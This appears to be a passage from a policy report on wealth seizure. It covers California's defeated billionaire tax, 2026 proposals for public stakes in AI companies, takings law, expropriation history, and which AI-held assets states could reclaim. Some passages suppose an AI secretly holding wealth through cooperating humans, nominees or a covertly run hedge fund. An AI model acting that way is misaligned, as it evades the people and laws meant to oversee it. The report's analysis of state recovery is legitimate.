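Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, gives an older explanation, that Californians have often used the ballot to reject or limit taxes. However, Proposition 3 passed on the same day, so voters were not against taxing the rich as such. Colorado adopted higher rates on large incomes that day, and Washington kept its 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million. The comparison with Proposition 3 does not cleanly test the effect of campaign money, because that measure's supporters had far more money than its opponents and it continued a tax that people were already paying.

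Proposition 41 is better evidence that spending has limits, because the same donors supported it and it lost. In 2022 gambling companies and Native American tribes spent hundreds of millions of dollars on two rival measures to legalize sports betting, and voters rejected both. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber concluded in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking initiatives than at passing them. The tax's defeat fits her finding, but Proposition 42's narrow passage is an exception.

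Proposition 40 failed by only 5.6 points, so it would have passed if about three voters in a hundred had switched sides. The advertising, the governor or the teachers' union could each easily have swayed that many. The opponents' money was probably enough to change the result, but it might not have been without respected allies on the same side.

The union says it may try again in 2028. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, opposed the tax but said its support was a clear signal that people don't think everyone in California pays a fair share. The legislature cannot lift the ban by itself, so voters would have to repeal it as well as approve a new tax. Unless they also repealed the part of the ban that covers residence dates, the new measure would have to use a date after it took effect, which would again give owners time to leave.

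## Proposals in 2026 for public ownership of AI companies

While Californians debated a tax on billionaires, several American politicians and executives proposed giving the federal government or the public a share of the wealth that AI creates, which now belongs to the AI companies and their shareholders. In June investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $965 billion. By October its rival OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

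### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made the most far-reaching proposal. On June 1, he argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models on the knowledge of humanity, so humanity should benefit from the wealth. He introduced a bill, S. 4825, on June 18. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, and by August it had gone no further and had no cosponsors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

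The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would impose what it calls an excise tax, which companies would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10 percent would then own 5. The government would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners, including the shares with extra votes that founders often use to keep control, so a founder with 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30. If the company later gave an engineer 1,000 shares, it would owe the government another 1,000. The penalty for underpayment would be based on a 60 percent stake.

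The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if it were run mainly from the United States.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares entitled it to. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that required a majority shareholder vote, but it would need votes from other shareholders to pass one.

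*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the valuations above, would be worth only about $1.2 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

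It is unclear where the cash for the payout would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects it to come from dividends but admits that many AI companies make no profit yet. It also reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the proposal's text provides only that payouts shall not require a sale. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who had proposed a similar tax, expect the fund to sell shares regularly.

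### Purchases, gifts and ordinary taxes

The government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel, having acquired 9.9 percent in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign days before announcing the deal. Trump said he had suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

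The government bought its stake in Intel, but it paid with grants that it had already awarded to the company and not yet handed over. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in the share price cut its value to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. If the shares would have risen anyway, most of the government's gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

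In June Trump suggested that "pieces could be given to the American public", without explaining who would pay for them. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares in savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for each leading AI company to give the US government 5 percent of its equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's stake would be worth $70 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that the offer could improve relations with the administration and head off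 public anger. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the possibility of an ordinary tax. He wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. Amodei made this conditional on large job losses and offered it as one option among several, though Chivers describes it as a proposal to tax AI firms.

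| Proposal or deal | Government's share | Government's payment | Type | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | $8.9 billion | Purchase, under pressure | Government owns the shares |
| Sanders bill | 50% of each large AI company | Nothing | Tax in form, seizure of half in effect | In committee in August |
| Altman's idea | 5% of each leading AI company | Nothing | Gift | No deal announced |
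| Trump's remarks on OpenAI and Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Purchase or gift | No decision announced |
| Amodei's essay | None | Not applicable | Tax in money | No bill based on it |

### Whether a tax in shares is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", normally the market price. Governments owe no compensation for taxes. If the courts treated the Sanders levy as a tax, the shares would cost the public nothing. If they treated it as a taking, the government would owe roughly what the shares were worth, and the public would gain votes in the companies but little wealth.

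Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Sanders' plan is plainly a taking. Shares are private property, and taking only half of them is still a taking. The Supreme Court required compensation even when New York made a landlord accept a small cable box on her roof. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, Congress could take anyone's house by describing it as a tax payable in houses. Somin also points out that Sanders openly wants control of the companies as well as money.

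Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that nothing in the Constitution requires people to pay taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in empty shells from oyster packers, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. The professors argue that shares, like shells, are ordinary articles of commerce.

The oyster case is weaker support than it seems. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for requiring them to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The growers' opponents had cited the oyster case, but the Court said it did not apply because wild oysters belonged to the state and the raisins belonged to the growers. The Sanders bill declares AI "a public resource", which would make AI companies more like the oyster packers. But the companies' shares have private owners, and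 judges need not accept a declaration by Congress that AI belongs to the public. Somin objects that nearly everything people make draws on knowledge that others built up.

A better argument for supporters is that shareholders would keep all their shares, because the company would pay the tax by issuing new ones. A court would have to decide whether halving the value and voting power of existing shares amounts to taking them.

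The bill calls its tax an "excise" to avoid a second constitutional problem. According to FindLaw's summary of *Moore v. United States*, Congress must divide a direct tax, such as one on property, among the states by population, but not a tax on activities or transactions. A state with 2 percent of the population would have to pay 2 percent of a direct tax, even if it had no AI companies. The bill therefore taxes "AI activity", but opponents could argue that the amount depends on the company's equity rather than its activity. A company with $201 million in AI sales would give up half its shares, as would one with $100 billion.

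Somin thinks that pressing companies to sell or give up stakes, as Trump did with Intel, could also be challenged in court but is less obviously unconstitutional. The government could also take a whole AI company if Congress authorized it and the owners were compensated. American law therefore poses no great obstacle to the remedy reading, but it gives less support to the incentive reading, because owners who expect to be paid the market price have little to fear.

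### Control by politicians

Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the bill gives the votes to a bipartisan commission modeled on the Federal Reserve. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, no more than four could belong to one party, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But the president would have to choose members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that held the White House and both chambers would control every nomination.

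Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects to state ownership even with independent managers. He argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the government cannot be neutral if it owns part of the AI companies that it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that companies and government are already entangled, on worse terms. They cite an incident in which the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, and they describe a voluntary deal between Trump and Altman as a bribe to delay regulation. A public statute would be more transparent than private bargains, but it would not remove the conflict of interest that DeHaven describes.

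The yearly payments could make that conflict worse. They would depend on the fund's market value, so a safety rule that lowered AI share prices by a fifth would reduce a $1,000 payment to $800. The government would then have to justify the rule to every voter. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders holds up as a model, limits its stake in any listed company to 10 percent.

The commission would also place directors on the boards of competing firms. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating them, but the American Action Forum doubts in *An End to AI Competition* that anyone could enforce this ban when all the directors have the same goals.

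Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the concern that the plan would cost ordinary savers money, because their pension funds own AI shares. Someone with $50,000 in fully taxed companies would lose about $25,000 and receive about $1,000 a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders, who are most able to pay.

### Events since October

In a TIME interview published on October 1, Trump said of US stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He firmly rejected nationalizing the leading AI labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

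His administration kept buying into other companies. By late October it had announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to buy them, and had spent about $30 billion. CBS News cites a Cato count of 41 companies. Congress had not approved this program, although it had approved the bank rescues of 2008.

In November Trump turned to Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. The company's board had dismissed Jensen Huang as chief executive over alleged misconduct and reinstated him on November 23, reportedly under pressure from the White House. The next day Trump said it was "probably not too late" for a government stake, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. On December 1 the news site Semafor reported that he was considering a stake. Trump owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

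Democrats won control of Congress in November, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes. The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first, and TAG24 gives it virtually no chance of passing. Sanders could introduce it again, but Trump could veto it.

Politicians in both parties now accept that the government may own part of an AI company, and Trump showed with Intel that a president can get a stake within days from a company that needs federal money. Cato Institute (2026) argues that his deals opened the way for Sanders. Taking large stakes without payment has much less support. Sanders found no cosponsors for a 50 percent levy, and Californians had just rejected a 5 percent levy on billionaires.

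All these proposals concern shares that people and institutions own. An AI that kept its earnings in the bank account of a person who cooperated with it would have no shares for the government to dilute, and a hedge fund that an AI secretly ran would escape the Sanders tax if the fund sold no AI products.

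## How often states seize wealth and what decides the outcome

Famous seizures give a poor idea of how often states take property, because few people write about the firms that were never seized. Several scholars have listed every case they could find of a developing country taking over a foreign-owned firm. Their lists suggest that the yearly risk to an average firm was below 1 percent even in the worst decades, and that a small number of governments carried out most of the seizures.

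### Counting expropriations

Stephen Kobrin, an American scholar of international business, made the count that most later work extends. He counted acts, and Kennedy (1992) explains in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* that one act is the forced divestment of any number of firms in a single industry, in one country and one year. Taking 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka can therefore count the same as taking one large oil company in Peru. Kobrin included forced sales as well as formal decrees. For 1960 to 1976 he found 511 acts involving 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries.

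On a longer list, from 1922 to 2006, more than half of all acts date from 1970 to 1976, with a peak in 1974 and 1975. Counts that start in 1960 miss the first of the three waves that Decker and Bucheli distinguish. In that wave, in the 1920s and 1930s, revolutionary governments expelled foreign firms, especially from the energy sector.

A small number of governments were responsible for most of the 1970s peak in expropriations. Kennedy counts 598 acts in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. Twenty-eight governments committed 374 of them, about 13 each, while the other governments, more than 270 in all, averaged less than one. He calls the 28 mass expropriators because they took foreign firms in all the main sectors: banking, natural resources, services and manufacturing. Nineteen of them came to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and seven through elections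 or a peaceful independence movement. Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago fit neither group well, since their leaders seem to have expropriated mainly to win over radical opponents. Most of the 28 had the army's support and ruled former colonies where foreigners still owned the banks and mines. Their example encouraged other governments to take foreign property.

Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline in expropriations that began in the late 1970s. Governments had already nationalized most of the oil and mining industries, and memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had also become better at regulating foreign firms, so governments had less need to own them. Finally, countries in debt needed foreign capital.

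Kennedy warned that this could reverse if people blamed foreign firms and lenders for economic hardship. Michael Minor, in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (1994; LDC means less developed country), thought a revival unlikely because many governments now protected foreign investors by law and were selling state companies. The economist Christopher Hajzler's count for 1993 to 2006 suggests that Minor was too confident. Takings rose again from the mid-1990s, though they stayed below the level of the 1970s. They were most common in mining and oil and followed mineral prices, which also differs somewhat from Kennedy's prediction.

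### From a count to a yearly risk

Estimating the risk to a single firm also requires the number of firms that governments did not seize, which these counts leave out. Kobrin's count of 1,535 seized firms over 17 years comes to about 90 a year. If roughly 30,000 foreign-owned firms operated in developing countries at the time, which is only a guess, the yearly risk was about 0.3 percent. With half as many firms, it would have been about 0.6 percent.

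The risk was higher when measured by value, because governments preferred to seize large oil and mining companies. M. L. Williams estimated in 1975 that developing countries had nationalized about a fifth of the value of foreign investment between 1956 and 1972. That averages about 1.3 percent a year.

Neither average describes the risk that a particular owner faced. A mining company under one of Kennedy's 28 regimes was at far greater risk than a toothpaste factory elsewhere. The lists also cover only foreign firms in developing countries, so they exclude Japan's levy, the Western freezes and every owner who lost property to his own government. Those domestic owners may be the largest omission. The head of Russia's state property agency has said that more than 800 companies changed hands in the country's recent seizures, over half the number Kobrin found in 76 countries over 17 years.

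### What predicts a seizure

High oil prices and weak political institutions make oil nationalizations more likely, according to *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covers 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which the economists summarized in VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002. It related them to the gap between the oil price and its long-term trend, and to two features of a country's institutions, the limits on its executive and its level of democracy. The results held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so the pattern does not arise merely because some countries are always more prone to seizing oil companies.

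The price effect needs explaining, since a government could raise taxes when oil is expensive and leave the efficient company in charge. Guriev and his co-authors argue that no outsider can force a government to keep a contract, so the government will keep it only while it benefits from doing so.

Suppose a field earns a surplus of $100 million a year, and the contract gives the government $60 million. If the government seizes the field, it gets the whole surplus this year but only $50 million a year afterwards, because it runs the field less well. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing $10 million in every later year is equivalent to losing $100 million today, which is more than the $40 million the government gains this year. But if a price spike raises this year's surplus to $300 million, the government gains the company's $120 million share, and the seizure is profitable. A ruler who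 expects to lose office soon might discount the future at 30 percent. He would value the later losses at only about $33 million, so he would seize the field even in an ordinary year.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, object that the earlier model assumes companies can withhold their taxes, which they seldom do. In their own model, a government wants protection against low oil prices, and the company provides it by paying some tax even in bad years in return for a share of the profits in good ones. In good years, the government is tempted to break the deal. Because the company cannot be sure how much a seizure would harm a particular government, it may do best to offer generous terms to many governments and accept that a few will seize its fields.

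They examined 2,468 contracts in 38 countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Taxes rose almost linearly with the oil price, so few contracts gave governments a much larger share during a boom. Seizures were more likely when prices were high, when the country had expertise in oil production and when it would lose little by seizing. The finding on expertise seems to contradict Kobrin's view that growing competence made expropriation less common. But a state that can run oil wells can do without the foreign company, while a state with good tax inspectors can leave the company in place and collect more from it.

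Economic trouble does not seem to make expropriation more likely. Between 1971 and 2006, governments in financial crisis took foreign firms less often than other governments did, probably because they needed new loans. Default on foreign debt, another way to take from foreigners, is only loosely connected with downturns. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found in 2007 that about 60 percent of defaults since 1820 began when output was below its trend, not far above the half expected by chance.

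The public interest is also a poor predictor. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, a study in *Public Choice*, tested whether governments chose their targets by weighing national costs and benefits, and found that politicians' own interests fit the data better. This weakens the view that seizure is a remedy for dangerous fortunes, because a government acting on those interests might leave a dangerous fortune alone and seize a harmless one.

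### The cases compared

| Asset and instrument | Share taken | Payment | Time to complete | Owner's defence | Cost to the state | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican oil, 1938: decree | All of the companies' operations | About $130 million to the British, far less to the Americans | Days; payments until 1962 | Boycott, lawsuits, diplomacy | Exports halved; compensation | Yes |
| Iranian oil, 1951: law | All | £25 million | Months | Boycott, coup | Lost exports; fall of the government | Only the title |
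| Aramco, 1972–80: purchase | All, in stages | About book value | 8 years | Bargaining for crude and fees | Price and service fees | Yes |
| Orinoco oil, 2007: decree | All of two companies' stakes; control of the rest | Over $9 billion in awards, mostly uncollected | 4 months | Arbitration, claims on assets abroad | Legal debts, fewer willing investors | Yes, but private operators may return |
| Japanese fortunes, 1946–47: one-time levy | 25–90% of each slice above the exemption | None | Months | Disputes over valuation | Apparently small | Yes |
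| Top British and Swedish incomes, 1970s: yearly tax | Up to 98% and 102% of the last slice | None | Repeated yearly | Capital gains, perks, emigration | Avoidance, departures | No |
| Yukos, 2004–07: tax bills and auctions | Nearly all | Almost none | 3½ years | Bankruptcy filing, arbitration | Over $65 billion owed | Yes |
| Russian companies since 2022: lawsuits | Usually a controlling stake | None | Often days or weeks in court | Loyalty, offers of money | Decaying assets, cheap resale | Mostly, so far |
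| Russian businessmen's assets since 2022: freeze | Use of the assets; title to about 5% | None | Days | Relatives, trusts, courts | Upkeep, retaliation | The freeze mostly; confiscation is rare |
| Russian reserves since 2022: freeze | Use of about €300 billion, and some income | None | Days | Lawsuits, retaliation | Losses for firms in Russia | Yes, so far |
| Californian fortunes, 2026: proposed levy | None; 5% proposed | None | Failed after a year | Moving away, campaign spending | Departures | Never began |

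The table gives more weight to large seizures than to typical ones. It also rates seizures by whether the state kept what it took, which can conceal who controlled the assets. Kennedy reports that, according to some analysts, former owners in Morocco kept effective control of the businesses the state had expropriated.

Oil seizures have tended to last. Mahdavi (2014) gives estimates that state companies hold between 73 and 95 percent of the world's oil reserves, depending on whether the count includes all the oil in a nationalized industry or only the state companies' share of production. Some of that oil, though, never belonged to a foreign company.

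### Conditions for a successful seizure

Five conditions recur in successful seizures. The state could see the asset and controlled the place or custodian that held it, and these two conditions come closest to being requirements. The state usually also had a legal pretext, could run the asset afterwards and could bear the retaliation.

Japan's levy worked largely because the government had already forced cash into frozen bank accounts. British tax inspectors could tax only the investment income that owners had not turned into something else. Western governments relied on banks and registries to identify the assets they froze. Layers of companies hid the ownership of a Delaware trust linked to Suleiman Kerimov, and the US Treasury did not block its money until four years after sanctioning him.

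States can seize property in places they control, which is why Mexico could occupy the oil fields within days and Belgium can hold Russia's bonds. The exception is the Russian court ruling that made Raiffeisen pay Rasperia's claims against Strabag. A state that cannot reach its target's property may take a third party's instead, but the target loses nothing unless the third party can recover the money from it.

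Pretexts are easy to find where courts defer to the government. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened Royal Dutch Shell's license for the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project. Shell then sold half of its 55 percent share for $7.5 billion, which Stroebel and van Benthem say was thought to be far below market value. Western governments had no such pretext against most sanctioned Russians, so they froze much of their property but confiscated little of it. Venezuela, however, kept ConocoPhillips's projects even after arbitrators ruled the seizure unlawful. A good legal case therefore matters most to a government that obeys its own courts or has property that foreign courts could seize.

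Mexico and Saudi Arabia were able to run their oil industries after the takeover, though the Saudis paid the former owners to help. Venezuela's output collapsed, yet the state kept the projects. Poor management reduces what a state earns from a seizure but does not necessarily reverse it. A government that takes a company because it considers the owner dangerous may not care whether the company makes money, unless the public depends on what the company produces.

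Iran met the other conditions fairly well in 1951 but could not withstand the boycott and the coup. It was also acting alone. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), it was the first Middle Eastern oil producer to try to expropriate foreign oil holdings, at a time when the companies set prices and output in the Persian Gulf by themselves. Mahdavi argues that a state suffers less for nationalizing when others have already done it, which may be one reason takings came in waves. Mexico was also vulnerable, to American pressure over silver, but it won because Washington wanted its friendship in the war. How much retaliation a state faces depends on how much its opponents want something else from it.

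### Seizures that left no record

These conditions come from recorded seizures, most of which at least began. A government that considers taking a company and decides against it leaves little trace. Britain's planned wealth tax of 1974 is known because ministers announced it, and the American attempt to buy Aramco in 1943 is known because a Senate subcommittee later investigated it. If most of the plans that officials dropped privately would have failed, the record makes seizure look easier than it is. Successful threats have the opposite effect, because when an owner sells cheaply or pays more tax to avoid a seizure, the state takes wealth that a list of expropriations may miss.

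The five conditions may also fit many states that seized nothing. Norway in the 1970s knew where the foreign companies' oil was, controlled the fields and had enough allies to withstand some retaliation. When prices rose, it introduced a special petroleum tax in 1975 and left the companies their existing stakes. Testing how well the conditions predict seizure requires counting states like Norway as well as those that seized assets, like Mexico, and comparative studies do this mainly for oil.

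The estimate of yearly risk has a similar bias, because companies choose where to invest. Firms that expected a government to seize their mines probably never dug them, so they are missing from the counts of both seized firms and firms left alone. Kobrin's figures describe the risk to investors who had judged it acceptable, and the risk was probably higher for those who stayed away.

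## Which forms of AI-held wealth states could most easily take back

To seize wealth, a state must be able to see the asset and reach whoever holds it, and both depend on the form the wealth takes. A bank can block an account within hours of receiving an order, but an order cannot make customers stop trusting a supplier. A court also needs to know who legally owns the wealth, and at present that is never the AI.

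### Who owns what an AI controls

No country appears to let an AI own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs have neither rights nor duties under American law and are the property of the companies that make them. They propose giving AIs property and contract rights. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never created one. South Africa registered a patent in 2021 that names an AI as the inventor, but the patent belongs to the man who built the system.

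Some American states deny AI legal personhood by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022, four of which have become law. It expects them to have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own. Idaho's 2022 statute, the first, denies personhood to AI, animals and "environmental elements" but does not affect existing companies, according to the text reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023). North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023).

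A 2024 Utah law forbids every government entity in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers land, plants and the weather, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026). An animal-rights group has challenged the law, arguing that it intrudes on the courts' powers, and the case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Tennessee law dated April 28, 2026, excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" throughout the state code, according to FastDemocracy.

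The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that he wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill had three committee hearings in the autumn of 2025. Claggett also chairs the committee, and on November 9, 2026 he said that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The bill will die unless it passes by December 31, when the session ends.

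Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April 21. Bills were pending in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington in June. A Kentucky legislator announced another in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Two proposals would let AIs run companies, though not own them outright. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware plan for a legal entity run by an AI agent. The entity could sign contracts, own property and be sued, under a regulator's supervision. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted "non-human corporations", but the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage its AI causes, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still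 can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the bill would also require a human promoter with unlimited liability.

To reach an AI's wealth, a court has to act on the person or company with title to it. It can order the holder to hand over the asset, and fine or jail a holder who refuses. The hard part is identifying the holder, or showing that the holder only acts for the AI, much as sanctions officials ask who really controls a company. Ohio's bill would attribute the assets to the person responsible for the AI's "development, deployment, or operation". If one firm built the model, another deployed it and a customer ran it, the bill does not settle which of the three owns the money.

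If nobody admits to running an AI, its account would have no owner, and American states already take custody of bank accounts that no owner has used for several years. Because the AI lacks title, its nominee could also spend the money himself, and the AI could not sue him.

### A ranking of seven forms of wealth

The table lists forms of wealth from easiest to hardest to take back. It assumes that the government has found the asset and has legal grounds to act. The third column gives the time needed to stop the holder from using the asset, since transferring title usually takes much longer.

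| Form of wealth | Who must obey | Time needed | Does the value survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | The bank | Hours or days | Yes, apart from inflation |
| Listed shares | The broker or securities depository | Days | Mostly, if the company can do without the AI |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Hours or days | Yes, while the issuer can redeem them |
| Land and data centres | The land registry and the people on site | A day, once police are ready | Land keeps its value; chips lose it within years |
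| Patents and copyrights | The registry and courts of each country | Days or weeks | The legal right does, but the skill behind it may not |
| Cryptocurrency held by private key | Whoever has the key | Often years | Yes, if the state gets the key |
| Know-how and customer loyalty | Nobody | No fixed time | Little, except what belongs to a trademark |

### Deposits, shares and stablecoins

In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against truckers who had blocked the center of Ottawa to protest vaccine rules. It told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without a court order, and protected the banks from lawsuits. Within about a week they had frozen roughly 200 accounts holding C$7.8 million. A federal judge did not rule until January 2024 that the government had been wrong to use the emergency powers.

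Listed shares are nearly as exposed as deposits, because investors seldom hold paper certificates and a broker or depository can refuse to carry out a sale. Rasperia's frozen shares in Strabag have kept their value. The United States went further than a freeze in 1942, when it seized more than 90 percent of the shares in General Aniline & Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film. It took them from a Swiss company that it believed was acting for the German chemical group IG Farben. The government kept the business running and sold the shares for $329 million in 1965, after settling with the Swiss company.

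A company that depends on an AI might not survive a change of owner as well as one that doesn't. Suppose a fund earns $50 million a year because an AI picks its investments. If the government takes the shares and shuts the AI down, it gets the fund's existing investments but loses the future profits from the AI's choices, which may have made up most of the shares' price.

*Stablecoins* are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. Like bitcoin, they move between addresses on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. But the largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address through a function in the token's software, so that the holder keeps the tokens but cannot send them.

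In November 2023 Tether, which was not an American company, froze about $225 million of its tokens after an investigation with the US Justice Department into a fraud ring. It later canceled those tokens and issued the same number to an address the government controlled. Prosecutors did not ask a court to order their forfeiture until June 2025. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires anyone issuing stablecoins in the United States to be able to seize, freeze or cancel tokens on a lawful order. A government that takes tokens through the issuer also depends on the issuer's solvency, because a token is worth a dollar only while the issuer can pay one.

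### Land, data centres and patents

A state can easily take land because land cannot leave the country and the state keeps the registry that records who owns it. A data centre is similar, although its owner or customers may lose a good deal in a seizure. In September 2019, after an investigation of nearly five years, hundreds of German police raided a data centre in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach. They seized hundreds of servers and ended the business in a day. The operators had rented servers to drug markets and other criminal sites, and courts later convicted them.

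An AI needs computers to run, so a data centre is worth more to it than its price. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) build on this dependence in *How to Count AIs*. They propose that AIs hold their resources through companies that identifiable humans own and AIs run. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and a sale of its assets without the certificate would have no legal effect. A state could then see the assets and would know whose company to sue or fine. Arbel and his colleagues do not expect enough AI users to adopt the arrangement voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

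Delay matters more in the seizure of a data centre than of farmland, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. An owner who fought the seizure in court for five years might win back equipment that hardly anyone wanted. The government would have a similar problem if it won the case but had left the machines switched off in the meantime.

Patents and copyrights exist only because the state enforces them, so it can reassign them by law. During the First World War the United States seized German-owned patents. In 1919 it sold several thousand of them, mostly chemical patents, for less than $300,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body that licensed them to American firms. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena estimated in 2012 that compulsory licensing of German patents increased American invention in the affected fields by about 20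 percent.

The patents did not immediately make American firms good at chemistry. DuPont had trouble making dyes from them, and in the early 1920s it hired chemists away from Germany.

An AI may also have fewer intellectual property rights for a state to take. An American appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to get copyright, and Britain's Supreme Court held in December 2023 that only a person can be an inventor under its patent law. If an AI invents something with no human contribution, there may be no patent. Competitors could then copy the product freely, which would limit the AI's profits without a seizure, unless the AI can keep the method secret or a person claims to have invented it.

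### Gold in 1933 and bitcoin today

Assets that people hold themselves are harder for a state to take, because it cannot order a custodian to hand them over. The largest attempt to collect such assets in the United States began on April 5, 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to deliver their gold coins, bars and gold certificates to the banks by May 1. The banks paid them $20.67 an ounce in other money. Each person could keep $100 in gold coin, and the order made exceptions for collectors and for trades that used gold. Anyone else who kept gold risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

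Official statistics put the gold coin in public circulation at about $571 million at the end of February 1933, $367 million at the end of March and $287 million in January 1934. People had given up about half of it within a year. But most of that came back in March, before Roosevelt's order, after the Federal Reserve announced that it would list people who had withdrawn gold and not returned it. People turned in only about 22 percent of the coin still outstanding at the time of the order.

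That figure probably understates how many people complied. The remaining $287 million included coins that owners had lost, melted down or taken abroad over the decades, and coins they could lawfully keep. It is unknown how much of it people kept illegally.

The state had no such difficulty with gold held in institutions. In January 1934 Congress transferred all the Federal Reserve's gold to the Treasury. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had more than 5,000 ounces in a vault at Chase National Bank, and the bank refused to let him withdraw it. A judge found the order invalid because Roosevelt, not the Treasury secretary, had signed it. The government issued a corrected order and got the gold.

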